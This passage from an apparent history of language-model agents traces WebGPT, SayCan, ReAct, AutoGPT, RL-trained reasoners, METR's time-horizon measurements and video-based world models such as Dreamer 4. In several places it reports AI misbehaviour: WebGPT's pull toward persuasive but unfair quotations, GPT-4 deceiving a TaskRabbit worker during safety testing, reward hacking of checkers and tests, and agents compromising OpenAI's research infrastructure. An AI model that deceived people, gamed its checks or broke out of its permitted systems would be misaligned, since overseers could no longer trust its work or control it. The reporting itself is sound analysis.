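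People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on the forum site Reddit 69% of the time. Most of the improvement over imitation came from generating 64 answers and choosing the best, which people preferred to a single answer from the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time. When that model was trained further with RL, people preferred its answers to the original's only 58% of the time, and RL added little when combined with the choice among 64.

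Nakano and colleagues also noticed a problem that researchers writing about oracles had predicted for systems rewarded for their answers. Their procedure favoured answers with quotations that the human judges would find convincing, even if the quotations did not represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question.

WebGPT's browser could only send searches and follow existing links. With access to web forms, a model might edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit, and RL would reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened to try it. Nakano and colleagues considered the risk very low for WebGPT, but wrote that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with its capabilities.

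### SayCan

In April 2022, a Google team used a language model to direct a robot in an office kitchen. Asked for help with a spilled drink, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that does not have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, solved this by letting the model choose only from a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge". Their system, SayCan, picks the skill with the highest value of

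p(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × p(skill will succeed | current situation)

The language model, Google's PaLM, supplies the first probability. The second comes from a network that the team trained with RL to estimate from the camera image whether the robot can complete the skill. If no sponge is in view, the numbers might be:

| Skill | Useful next step | Will succeed now | Product |
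|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 |

The robot looks for a sponge. The program adds that step to the prompt and scores every skill again, repeating until "done" gets the highest score.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out successfully 74% of the time. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Using the language model alone, without the estimates of success, SayCan chose a correct sequence only 67% of the time. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, a smaller language model, lowered the success rate in the mock kitchen from 74% to 61%, so using a better text predictor improved the robot's performance without any new robot data.

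SayCan used PaLM without changing its weights, and Google published both in the same month, so the language model's lag to a first demonstration was zero. The robot's skills, however, had been trained separately from human demonstrations and reinforcement learning. In the mock kitchen, the robot completed every instruction that needed a single skill but only 47% of the longest tasks, mostly because the language model stopped too early, for example after bringing one object out of two. The language model also received no report when a skill failed. A follow-up system called Inner Monologue added such reports to the prompt.

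### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, published the loop that many later language-model agents use. In October 2022, they showed that a language model with unchanged weights acts much better if it also writes out its reasoning. The model produces two kinds of text. An action goes to the environment, which returns an observation. A thought has no effect outside the model, but stays in the text and so influences the words that follow. In outline:

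```
text = worked_examples + task
while True:
    thought = model(text)
    action  = model(text + thought)
    if action == "finish": break
    observation = run(action)
    text = text + thought + action + observation
```

ReAct prompted a language model to write thoughts as well as actions. A thought might split the task into parts, note which parts were complete, or suggest where people usually keep a desk lamp. In a simulated house, a version that wrote only actions kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't have one. WebGPT had needed thousands of demonstrations to learn its commands, but ReAct needed only one to six worked examples in the prompt.

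Yao and colleagues tested PaLM on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the program has to buy a product that fits a description:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% | 40.0% |
| Actions only | 45% | 30.1% |
| Trained by imitation | 37% | 29.1% |
| Trained by imitation and RL | – | 28.7% |
| Expert humans | – | 59.6% |

The ALFWorld figures are the best of several attempts, and ReAct averaged 57% across its six prompts. The trained system it was compared with had learned from 100,000 expert runs for each type of task. Yao and colleagues left out a stronger system from 2021, a small language model trained on about 3,500 tasks, because it had learned all the task types together. The WebShop result is better evidence that a prompted model can compete with trained ones, since ReAct, with one example in its prompt, beat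 systems trained on more than a thousand human demonstrations. This result came 29 months after GPT-3 and six months after PaLM.

ReAct helped less with factual questions. With access to Wikipedia, it checked claims more accurately than reasoning alone (60.9% against 56.3%), but did slightly worse on questions that required combining information from several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of its failures on those questions, 47% involved faulty reasoning, and the model commonly got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

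Researchers also disagree about why the method works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the gains on ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test task, not from the content of the thoughts or their place between actions. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could spoil the results, as one would expect from a text predictor continuing a familiar pattern. Yao and colleagues had written separate examples for each type of household task, so their test did not show whether the model could handle an unfamiliar type. Even so, *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still describes the loop as a general way to combine reasoning with actions.

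### AutoGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 30 March, 16 days later, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that runs GPT-4 in a loop towards any goal a user types in:

1. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals.
2. The program sends GPT-4 the goals, a list of available commands and notes on the work so far.
3. GPT-4 returns a plan and a command, such as a web search or an instruction to write a file.
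4. The program runs the command and adds the result to the notes.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until GPT-4 reports that it has finished or the user stops the program.

By default, the program waited for the user to approve each command, but a setting let it run commands without approval. GPT-4 was no longer a pure predictor by then, because OpenAI had also trained it with human feedback, which mainly shaped its answers to people.

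AutoGPT soon topped GitHub's list of trending projects. A commenter on *On AutoGPT*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, pointed out that BabyAGI, a similar program from the same weeks, was built by a venture capitalist, Yohei Nakajima. Neither program came from an AI laboratory. Another commenter reported that the most common trial task among AutoGPT's users was "make paperclips", a joke about a thought experiment in which an AI turns the world into paperclips. One user set up an agent called ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile messages on Twitter.

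Tallinn had described this kind of program in 2011, including a user who gives it a catastrophic goal. Karnofsky had expected people to give software control only once they were very confident that it was safe. AutoGPT's users did not wait for that confidence, but they risked little more than losing some files and running up a bill from OpenAI. The episode shows that people will quickly write the loop and try it, but it is weaker evidence about what a hospital or a bank would do with a more capable system.

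Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that a plan to keep AI non-agentic can work only if people don't wrap code around the models to turn them into agents, and people were clearly already doing so. Mowshowitz still welcomed these experiments because they reduced the risk of an "agent overhang", in which models keep improving while nobody builds agents from them, so the first serious attempt produces a very capable one.

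### Why AutoGPT usually failed

AutoGPT rarely finished difficult tasks. A reporter who asked it for a public figure's email address did not get a correct one. Users complained most about loops, in which the program kept attempting the same subtask. ReAct had the same fault, and Yao and colleagues suspected that it came from always choosing the most probable next word. Once the same thought and action have appeared twice in a text, they are quite likely to appear a third time.

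The program also lost track of its work. The standard version of GPT-4 could read about 8,000 tokens, or some 6,000 words, at a time. A few long web pages would fill that space, and the program then had to shorten or drop its older notes. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, explain that a language model stores nothing between calls, so an agent's only continuity is the text that the scaffold inserts each time. If that text is incomplete or slightly reworded, earlier decisions can be lost or reversed. A program that observes, chooses and acts is still an agent even if it forgets, but it is hard to rely on. Perrier and Bennett argue instead that people should stop treating these systems as normal agents because of this problem.

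Agents that forgot earlier steps and repeated them also wasted money. OpenAI charged at least 3 cents for every 1,000 tokens that GPT-4 read. When the model's 8,000-token context window was full, each step cost about 24 cents, so fifty steps cost about $12, whether or not the agent made progress.

Even without loops and lost notes, small errors would have stopped most long jobs. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and it can never recover from one, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent with 95% reliability per step would finish only 36% of twenty-step jobs. Its chance of success would fall below one half at the fourteenth step and to 0.6% by the hundredth. To finish twenty steps nine times out of ten, it would need 99.5% reliability per step, or a tenth as many errors.

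Neither assumption is quite true. An agent that noticed half of its errors and got one more try at each of those steps would finish the twenty-step job 59% of the time instead of 36%. Errors can also make further errors more likely. AutoGPT added its own output to its notes, so a false statement at step 3 became evidence at step 4, much as a guess at a paper's author did in the example from Douglas and colleagues. A person who reads each answer can catch a mistake before the next step builds on it.

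### From a demonstration to an agent people could rely on

The first demonstration of GPT-4 as an agent came before its public release, so the lag measured from release is negative. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, which tested whether it could gather money and copy itself to other computers. It could not, but in one test it persuaded a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to help by pretending to have poor eyesight. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later pointed out that people had guided the model more than early accounts suggested.

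Reliable agents took much longer. OpenAI's 2023 products for paying users included web browsing, plugins that connect to other companies' services, and a tool that writes and runs code. These mostly took a few steps and then returned control to the user. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a three-step job succeeds 86% of the time, and the user sees at once when it has failed. Short jobs were therefore useful at a per-step reliability that was far too low for long ones.

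A language model responds to a prompt and then stops, and AutoGPT made up for this by prompting the model again in a loop. The loop could not make the model more accurate, and better prompts could do so only up to a point, because the model learned nothing from a failed run. Some observers instead took AutoGPT's failures as a sign that language models lack agency, since they stop after each response and have no apparent wish to change anything.

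Yao and colleagues had already found a more promising approach in 2022. They collected 3,000 successful ReAct runs on the questions about Wikipedia and trained smaller versions of PaLM to predict them. ReAct had been the worst of four methods when these smaller models were only prompted, but it was the best after this training. A trained model with 8 billion parameters beat a 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods.

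## Language models trained to act, 2024 to 2026

Yao and colleagues had improved their agent by training it to copy its own successful runs. From 2024, AI companies trained models on their failures as well. They took a model that had learned to predict text, let it attempt problems with checkable answers, and used RL to reward attempts that reached the correct answer.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. Before it answers, o1 writes out its reasoning at length in a chain of thought. Earlier models could do this when prompted, but OpenAI used RL to train o1 to do it well. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the first one wasn't working. AutoGPT, which often repeated the same failed subtask, had needed these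 abilities.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for RL and as o1 spent more time on each question. Human judges strongly preferred the early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

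Comparing two different models does not isolate the effect of RL, and OpenAI published little about its method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method and a comparison of one model before and after RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which started as a text predictor called DeepSeek-V3-Base and was trained with RL without first learning from worked examples. During RL, its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human contestant's score.

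### One training step

R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps, and each went roughly as follows:

1. The program takes 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic whose answers a computer can check.
2. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each question. It samples each word from its predicted probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the submitted code on a set of tests. It gives a reward for a correct answer and another for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the requested format.
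4. The program compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of all 16 attempts at that question.
5. It changes the model's weights to make the text of the better attempts more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable.

For step 4, the program calculates each attempt's "advantage",

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the format is always right. If one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.9, and each of the others gets −0.26. If 12 are correct, each of those gets only +0.58 and each failure gets −1.7. A rare success therefore changes the weights more than a common one. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that question.

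The program also limits how much a single step can change the probabilities, and it applies a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. But it replaces the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model can move far from the original predictor over the full course of training.

A prompt changes only the text that the model reads, so GPT-4 learned nothing from AutoGPT's failures. With RL, a failure on one problem changes how the model approaches later ones. Nobody showed R1-Zero how to check its work, but during training its answers grew longer and it began to go back over earlier steps. It also suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

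The model gets better at whatever the checker rewards, so an error in the checker becomes part of the goal. Exploiting such errors is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to check R1-Zero's reasoning because the model might learn to exploit the network's mistakes, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had exploited its imagined game. DeepSeek later trained a more polished model, R1, partly on a network's estimates of what people prefer. It used those estimates only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

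### From answers to actions

R1-Zero received no new observations while it worked on a question, so it was not an agent. The same training works for agents if each attempt includes actions. For a coding agent, the question might be a bug report. The attempt would then be a series of commands and edits, with the computer's output after each one, and the checker would run tests that the repaired program should pass.

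If the tests pass after fifty commands, the update makes all fifty more probable, including any that were useless, so training takes many attempts to separate the helpful commands from the rest. The agent may also learn to pass the tests without repairing the program, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", in which its Claude model received screenshots and replied with mouse movements and keystrokes. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer jobs, while people complete about 72%. OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent, on 23 January 2025. Its model, trained partly with reinforcement learning, completed 38.1% of the OSWorld tasks.

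Coding agents became useful sooner. In February 2025, Anthropic previewed Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and fully released it in May. OpenAI launched its agent Codex the same month, using a version of o3, the successor to o1, trained by RL on real programming tasks. Software suits this kind of training because programmers already write tests that can check an agent's work automatically. They also keep old versions of their code, so they can easily undo an agent's mistakes.

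In April 2025, Anthropic published some of the first evidence of routine deployment, 25 months after GPT-4 and AutoGPT came out. It had analyzed 500,000 coding conversations. The user mostly handed the task over, instead of working through it with the model, in 79% of conversations with Claude Code and 49% of those with Anthropic's chat product.

In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. By February 2026, such trials had become harder to run because many developers had agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret (METR, 2026).

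### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known study measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues designed it around the time that a task takes a person, so that very different tasks share one scale. The method, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and METR's later updates describe it, has four stages:

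1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t, where p is the chance of success and t the length of the task.
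4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives p = ½.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so they worked more slowly than someone who knew the code.

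Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and use of tools. Later models improved faster:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
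| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every five months between the first and last rows of the table. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By 5 March, she considered that forecast much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

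These horizons are the task lengths at which agents fail half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers what would follow if an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 97 minutes and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

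### How reliable the horizons are

The newest figures are very imprecise because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best agents. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Analytical choices also matter more than they used to. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

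The human times are another weak point. Nguyen and Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) report that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. They also found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range and o3's was well above it, so the ratio of their horizons probably overstates the progress between them.

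Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong also supports the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

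A bigger limitation is that METR's original tasks all have clear instructions and automatic scoring, the conditions under which RL works best. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore tested models on harder and less clear-cut work in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design a new test for AI models, and METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed tests useful. Still, they rated the best recent attempts "borderline above the bar", and the best from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

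### Agents at work in 2026

The most detailed figures on delegation come from OpenAI's own research staff. Before June 2026, their agents ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure how much people use agents, not how much the agents accomplish, so time spent on a wrong approach counts as much as time spent finding a bug.

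People still made the important decisions. Agents did little high-level planning, and people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. In newer results that OpenAI published in November, agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

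The 46% figure implies a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours on real work, far below what METR's tests suggest for the best models. The gap looks even wider at 80% success, where *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. One of Naam's comparisons implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. However, the benchmark-based estimates are extrapolated from a different index of AI ability, not measured by METR. Some real requests may also be impossible or unclear. If a fifth of them were, no agent could succeed on more than 80%.

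These results cover whatever tasks researchers requested. On software tasks with clear goals, agents in December 2026 often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies run them in large teams. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours when an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Use outside research is also broad. Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) reports that OpenAI reaches more than a billion people a week and 2.5 million businesses. Many of them only ask a chatbot questions.

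OpenAI took some of its main precautions after it had begun relying on agents, although Karnofsky had expected people to test an agent's safety first. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the system that ran agents' code during training. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it added security and monitoring. In August, it restricted work on its new Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Computing use by models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing to other models.

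### How much of the ability comes from pretraining

RL needs successes to reward, and at first the predictor has to produce them. If a model gets 15.6% of its attempts right, as R1-Zero did on the exam before RL, and all the questions are equally hard, a group of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of including at least one success. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance falls to 1.6%, and almost all the computing is wasted. This may be one reason RL on long tasks became practical only after years of better pretraining.

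In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The RL-trained models solved more problems than the original predictors when allowed one attempt, but fewer when allowed hundreds. This suggests that RL had mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already find occasionally. By contrast, *ProRL* (2025) found that in some areas, after much longer training, a small model learned to solve problems that its predictor had never solved in any attempt.

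The history of time horizons also shows how much pretraining contributes. The horizon was already doubling about every seven months before o1, when companies used RL mainly to make models follow instructions and give answers people liked. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, estimates growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. The timing suggests that RL caused the acceleration, but pretraining, scaffolds and computing budgets also improved over the same years. The commentary predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL uses a large share of computing.

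Even if RL only makes a model more reliable, reliability matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot user can generate ten answers and choose the best. An agent halfway through a long job usually has to act on one answer, and some actions can't be undone. Even a low error rate per step makes most long jobs fail. A predictor can therefore have most of the knowledge an agent needs and still be a poor agent.

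### Predictors that learn from agents

As these methods spread, the start of a conversion became harder to date. DeepSeek released V3-Base on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoner trained with RL, 25 days later on 20 January 2025. But its technical report on V3 describes training the chat version of that model on the output of an earlier R1 model, so DeepSeek was already using an RL-trained reasoner to produce training data before the public could download V3-Base.

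The training of R1 alternated between prediction and RL. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how, after a round of RL, DeepSeek had the model write many answers, kept the best, and combined them with other material into about 800,000 examples. It trained the model to predict those examples and then used RL again. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's output, which gave them strong reasoning abilities through prediction alone. In both cases, the prediction stage trained models to match data that RL had shaped.

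Some developers now train models on records of agents' work before the usual post-training begins. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Alibaba describe an extra stage in which a model predicts synthetic examples of planning and tool use. They argue that without this stage, a model has to learn how to act and how to meet its developers' preferences at the same time. Other agent data enters pretraining data unintentionally, because people publish AI-written code and answers online and companies collect them with other web text. DeepSeek noticed that web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

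A model trained on many examples of an AI receiving a goal, calling tools and correcting its errors still only predicts what comes next, but a short prompt can make it continue in the same way. GPT-3's training data contained few such examples, and WebGPT's developers had to collect thousands of demonstrations to teach the model to browse.

The leading American companies rarely release a pure predictor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually train their most capable models with RL before release and announce them with scores on coding and computer use. The lag from release to competitive use can therefore be zero, even if the company spent months turning the predictor into an agent. The end of pretraining would be a better starting date, but companies seldom publish it.

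## Video generators as simulators for agents, 2023 to 2026

Robots and cars can't practise as easily as coding agents can. Simulators help, but engineers building one by hand have to program every object and force in it. Dreamer and MuZero learned their simulators instead, though each model covered only a single game or a narrow set of tasks. Video generators learn from large amounts of ordinary footage, so one model can cover kitchens, motorways and snowstorms. From 2023, researchers tried to turn these generators into simulators that agents could act in.

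### Adding actions to a video model

A text-to-video generator turns a written description into a finished clip. It predicts everything a camera would record, including what the people in the scene do, and has no input for an agent's choices. OpenAI's Sora, presented in February 2024, generated both Minecraft and a player moving around in it when a prompt mentioned the game, but nobody could steer that player. OpenAI still considered larger video models a promising path towards "general purpose simulators of the physical world", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text to video generator*.

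A written prompt also makes it hard to tell what a model has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generated video of a falling apple. The model may have learned how unsupported objects move, or it may only be following a prompt that mentions a falling apple. A simulator for agents has to produce the right outcome when the prompt doesn't describe it.

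UniSim, which appeared four months before Sora, predicted the next frames of a video from recent frames and an action, which could be a phrase or a robot's motor command. When its developers introduced it, they had already trained control policies inside it and run them on a real robot. *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* (2023), the UniSim paper, also describes the model's failures. If a user told a robot fixed to a tabletop to "wash hands", the table in the video might turn into a sink. An apple in a drawer could vanish when the drawer opened if the model's input no longer included the frames in which somebody put it there.

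A model like UniSim needs video paired with actions, but most video has no record of anyone's key presses or motor commands. DeepMind's first Genie model, from February 2024, got around this by inferring the actions. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Genie learned from unlabelled internet videos and generated playable two-dimensional worlds. During training, one network receives two successive frames and passes one of eight codes to a second network, which must predict the later frame from the earlier ones and the code. Eight codes are far too few to describe a picture, so training makes the code represent what can't be predicted from the earlier frames, which in a game is mostly the player's move. After training, a person or a program can control the game by choosing the codes.

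Genie 2 followed on 4 December 2024. It generated three-dimensional worlds from a single image that a person or an AI agent could move through with a keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it as a source of endless environments for training and evaluating agents, so the developers of this predictor had agents in mind from the start.

### Speed, memory and physics

A simulator has to generate frames in order, because an agent must see each frame before choosing its next action. Some video generators can't do this because they produce all the frames of a clip together and let later frames influence earlier ones. Speed was also an obstacle, because most video generators, like Diffuser, need many denoising steps to produce each frame. The main remedy, reviewed in *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is to train a fast model to reproduce in one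 step what a slow one does in several. One such method reduced the steps in Wan, an open video model, from 48 to 6.

Genie 2 could not respond in real time and produced at most 20 seconds of video. According to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, its successor Genie 3, released to a small group of testers in August 2025, responds in real time and runs for several minutes. Real-time speed is enough for a person but slow for training, because an agent that needs 1,000 hours of practice must spend 1,000 hours in one simulator or one hour in 1,000 simulators running in parallel.

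Memory is limited because most video generators have no compact state like the one PlaNet carried from step to step. They work from a window of recent frames, and a longer window takes more computation. Genie 3 can use up to a minute of its earlier output, so a user can walk away from a building and find it unchanged on returning. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which a game engine, or a program written by a coding agent, stores the state of the world and the video model only draws it. An apple left in a drawer would then stay there, but a person or coding agent would again have to program what each object can do.

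Video generators have become better at simulating physics, mainly with more data and larger models, but no developer has solved the problem completely. Sora could not show glass breaking correctly, and it sometimes showed a person biting into food without leaving a mark. Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to models learning which images tend to follow others rather than the underlying physical laws.

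A program can query a conventional simulator to check whether a cup is on the table, but a video model returns only images. Of 163 systems examined, only 6 let a program look up the state of objects or physical parameters while the simulation ran. This is a serious gap for reinforcement learning, which needs a way to determine whether the agent earned its reward.

### How Dreamer 4 was built

Dreamer 4, which DeepMind presented in September 2025, dealt with actions, speed and rewards in a single model. It learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft play that OpenAI had recorded from paid players for an earlier agent, VPT. The recordings include every key press and mouse movement, and they mark events such as crafting a tool. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* divides the training into three phases:

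1. **Pretraining.** One network learns to compress each frame. A second, the world model, learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. **Agent fine-tuning.** The developers add two small output networks, or "heads", to the world model. For a given task, such as "mine iron ore", the policy head predicts what the recorded players did next, and the reward head predicts whether they completed the task.
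3. **Imagination training.** The developers freeze the world model and add a value head that estimates future reward. Starting from recorded moments, the policy chooses actions, the world model predicts what follows, and the reward head scores it. RL then improves the policy.

After the second phase, the system is already an agent that imitates people. The third phase lets it do better than the people it copied, without playing the real game.

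Two details of the design keep the world model from predicting success merely because the agent is trying to succeed. The policy head receives the task, but the world model cannot use that information to predict future frames. Otherwise, it could learn that iron tends to appear when somebody is looking for it. The developers also trained the policy on extra recordings of completed tasks, but left them out of the world model's training because they would have made its predictions too optimistic. The parcel firm's records of the coast road misled its program in a similar way.

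In the third phase, training reduces the loss

L = ½ · mean₋[ln π(a|s)] − ½ · mean₊[ln π(a|s)] + 0.3 · mean[KL(π ‖ π_prior)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The first mean covers imagined actions that turned out worse than the value head expected, and reducing it makes them less likely. The second covers actions that turned out at least as well as expected, and training makes those more likely. The formula ignores how much better or worse they were, so a task with large rewards does not crowd out the others. The last term measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen copy of the imitation policy. Keeping the two close holds the agent to reasonable behaviour, and it also gives the policy less room to exploit errors in the imagined game, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did.

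The developers needed several changes to make the world model fast enough. The next table follows a selection of them, added one after another. Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares the statistics of generated and real videos, and a lower value is better:

| Version of the world model | Frames per second | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design, 64 denoising steps | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 steps, nothing else changed | 9.1 | 875 |
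| Trained to take steps of different sizes | 9.1 | 329 |
| Error measured on clean frames, with more weight on less noisy inputs | 9.1 | 102 |
| Final version, with a more efficient network | 21.4 | 57 |

Minecraft runs at 20 frames per second, so the final version keeps up with the real game on one graphics processor.

To check the predictions, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside each simulated game, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, but only 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator, and none in Lucid. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures that the player had not built soon appeared. People who place a few blocks often go on to build something, so this may be a reasonable prediction of the recordings, but it makes the simulator useless for learning to build.

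### Diamonds from recordings alone

The developers tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of the real game. An episode lasted an hour and began in a new world with no items:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, trained by imitation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Google's Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
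| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of imagination training. It added little to tasks the agent could already do, but it nearly doubled the success rate for an iron pickaxe and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. It also raised the number of diamonds from zero to seven, though seven in 1,000 hours of play is only a first demonstration.

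The two rows above them compare different starting points for imitation. Gemma 3 was trained on far more data, including images and text from outside the game, but the video predictor was a better starting point for a policy. Learning to predict what happens next in Minecraft evidently gave it much of the knowledge needed to play.

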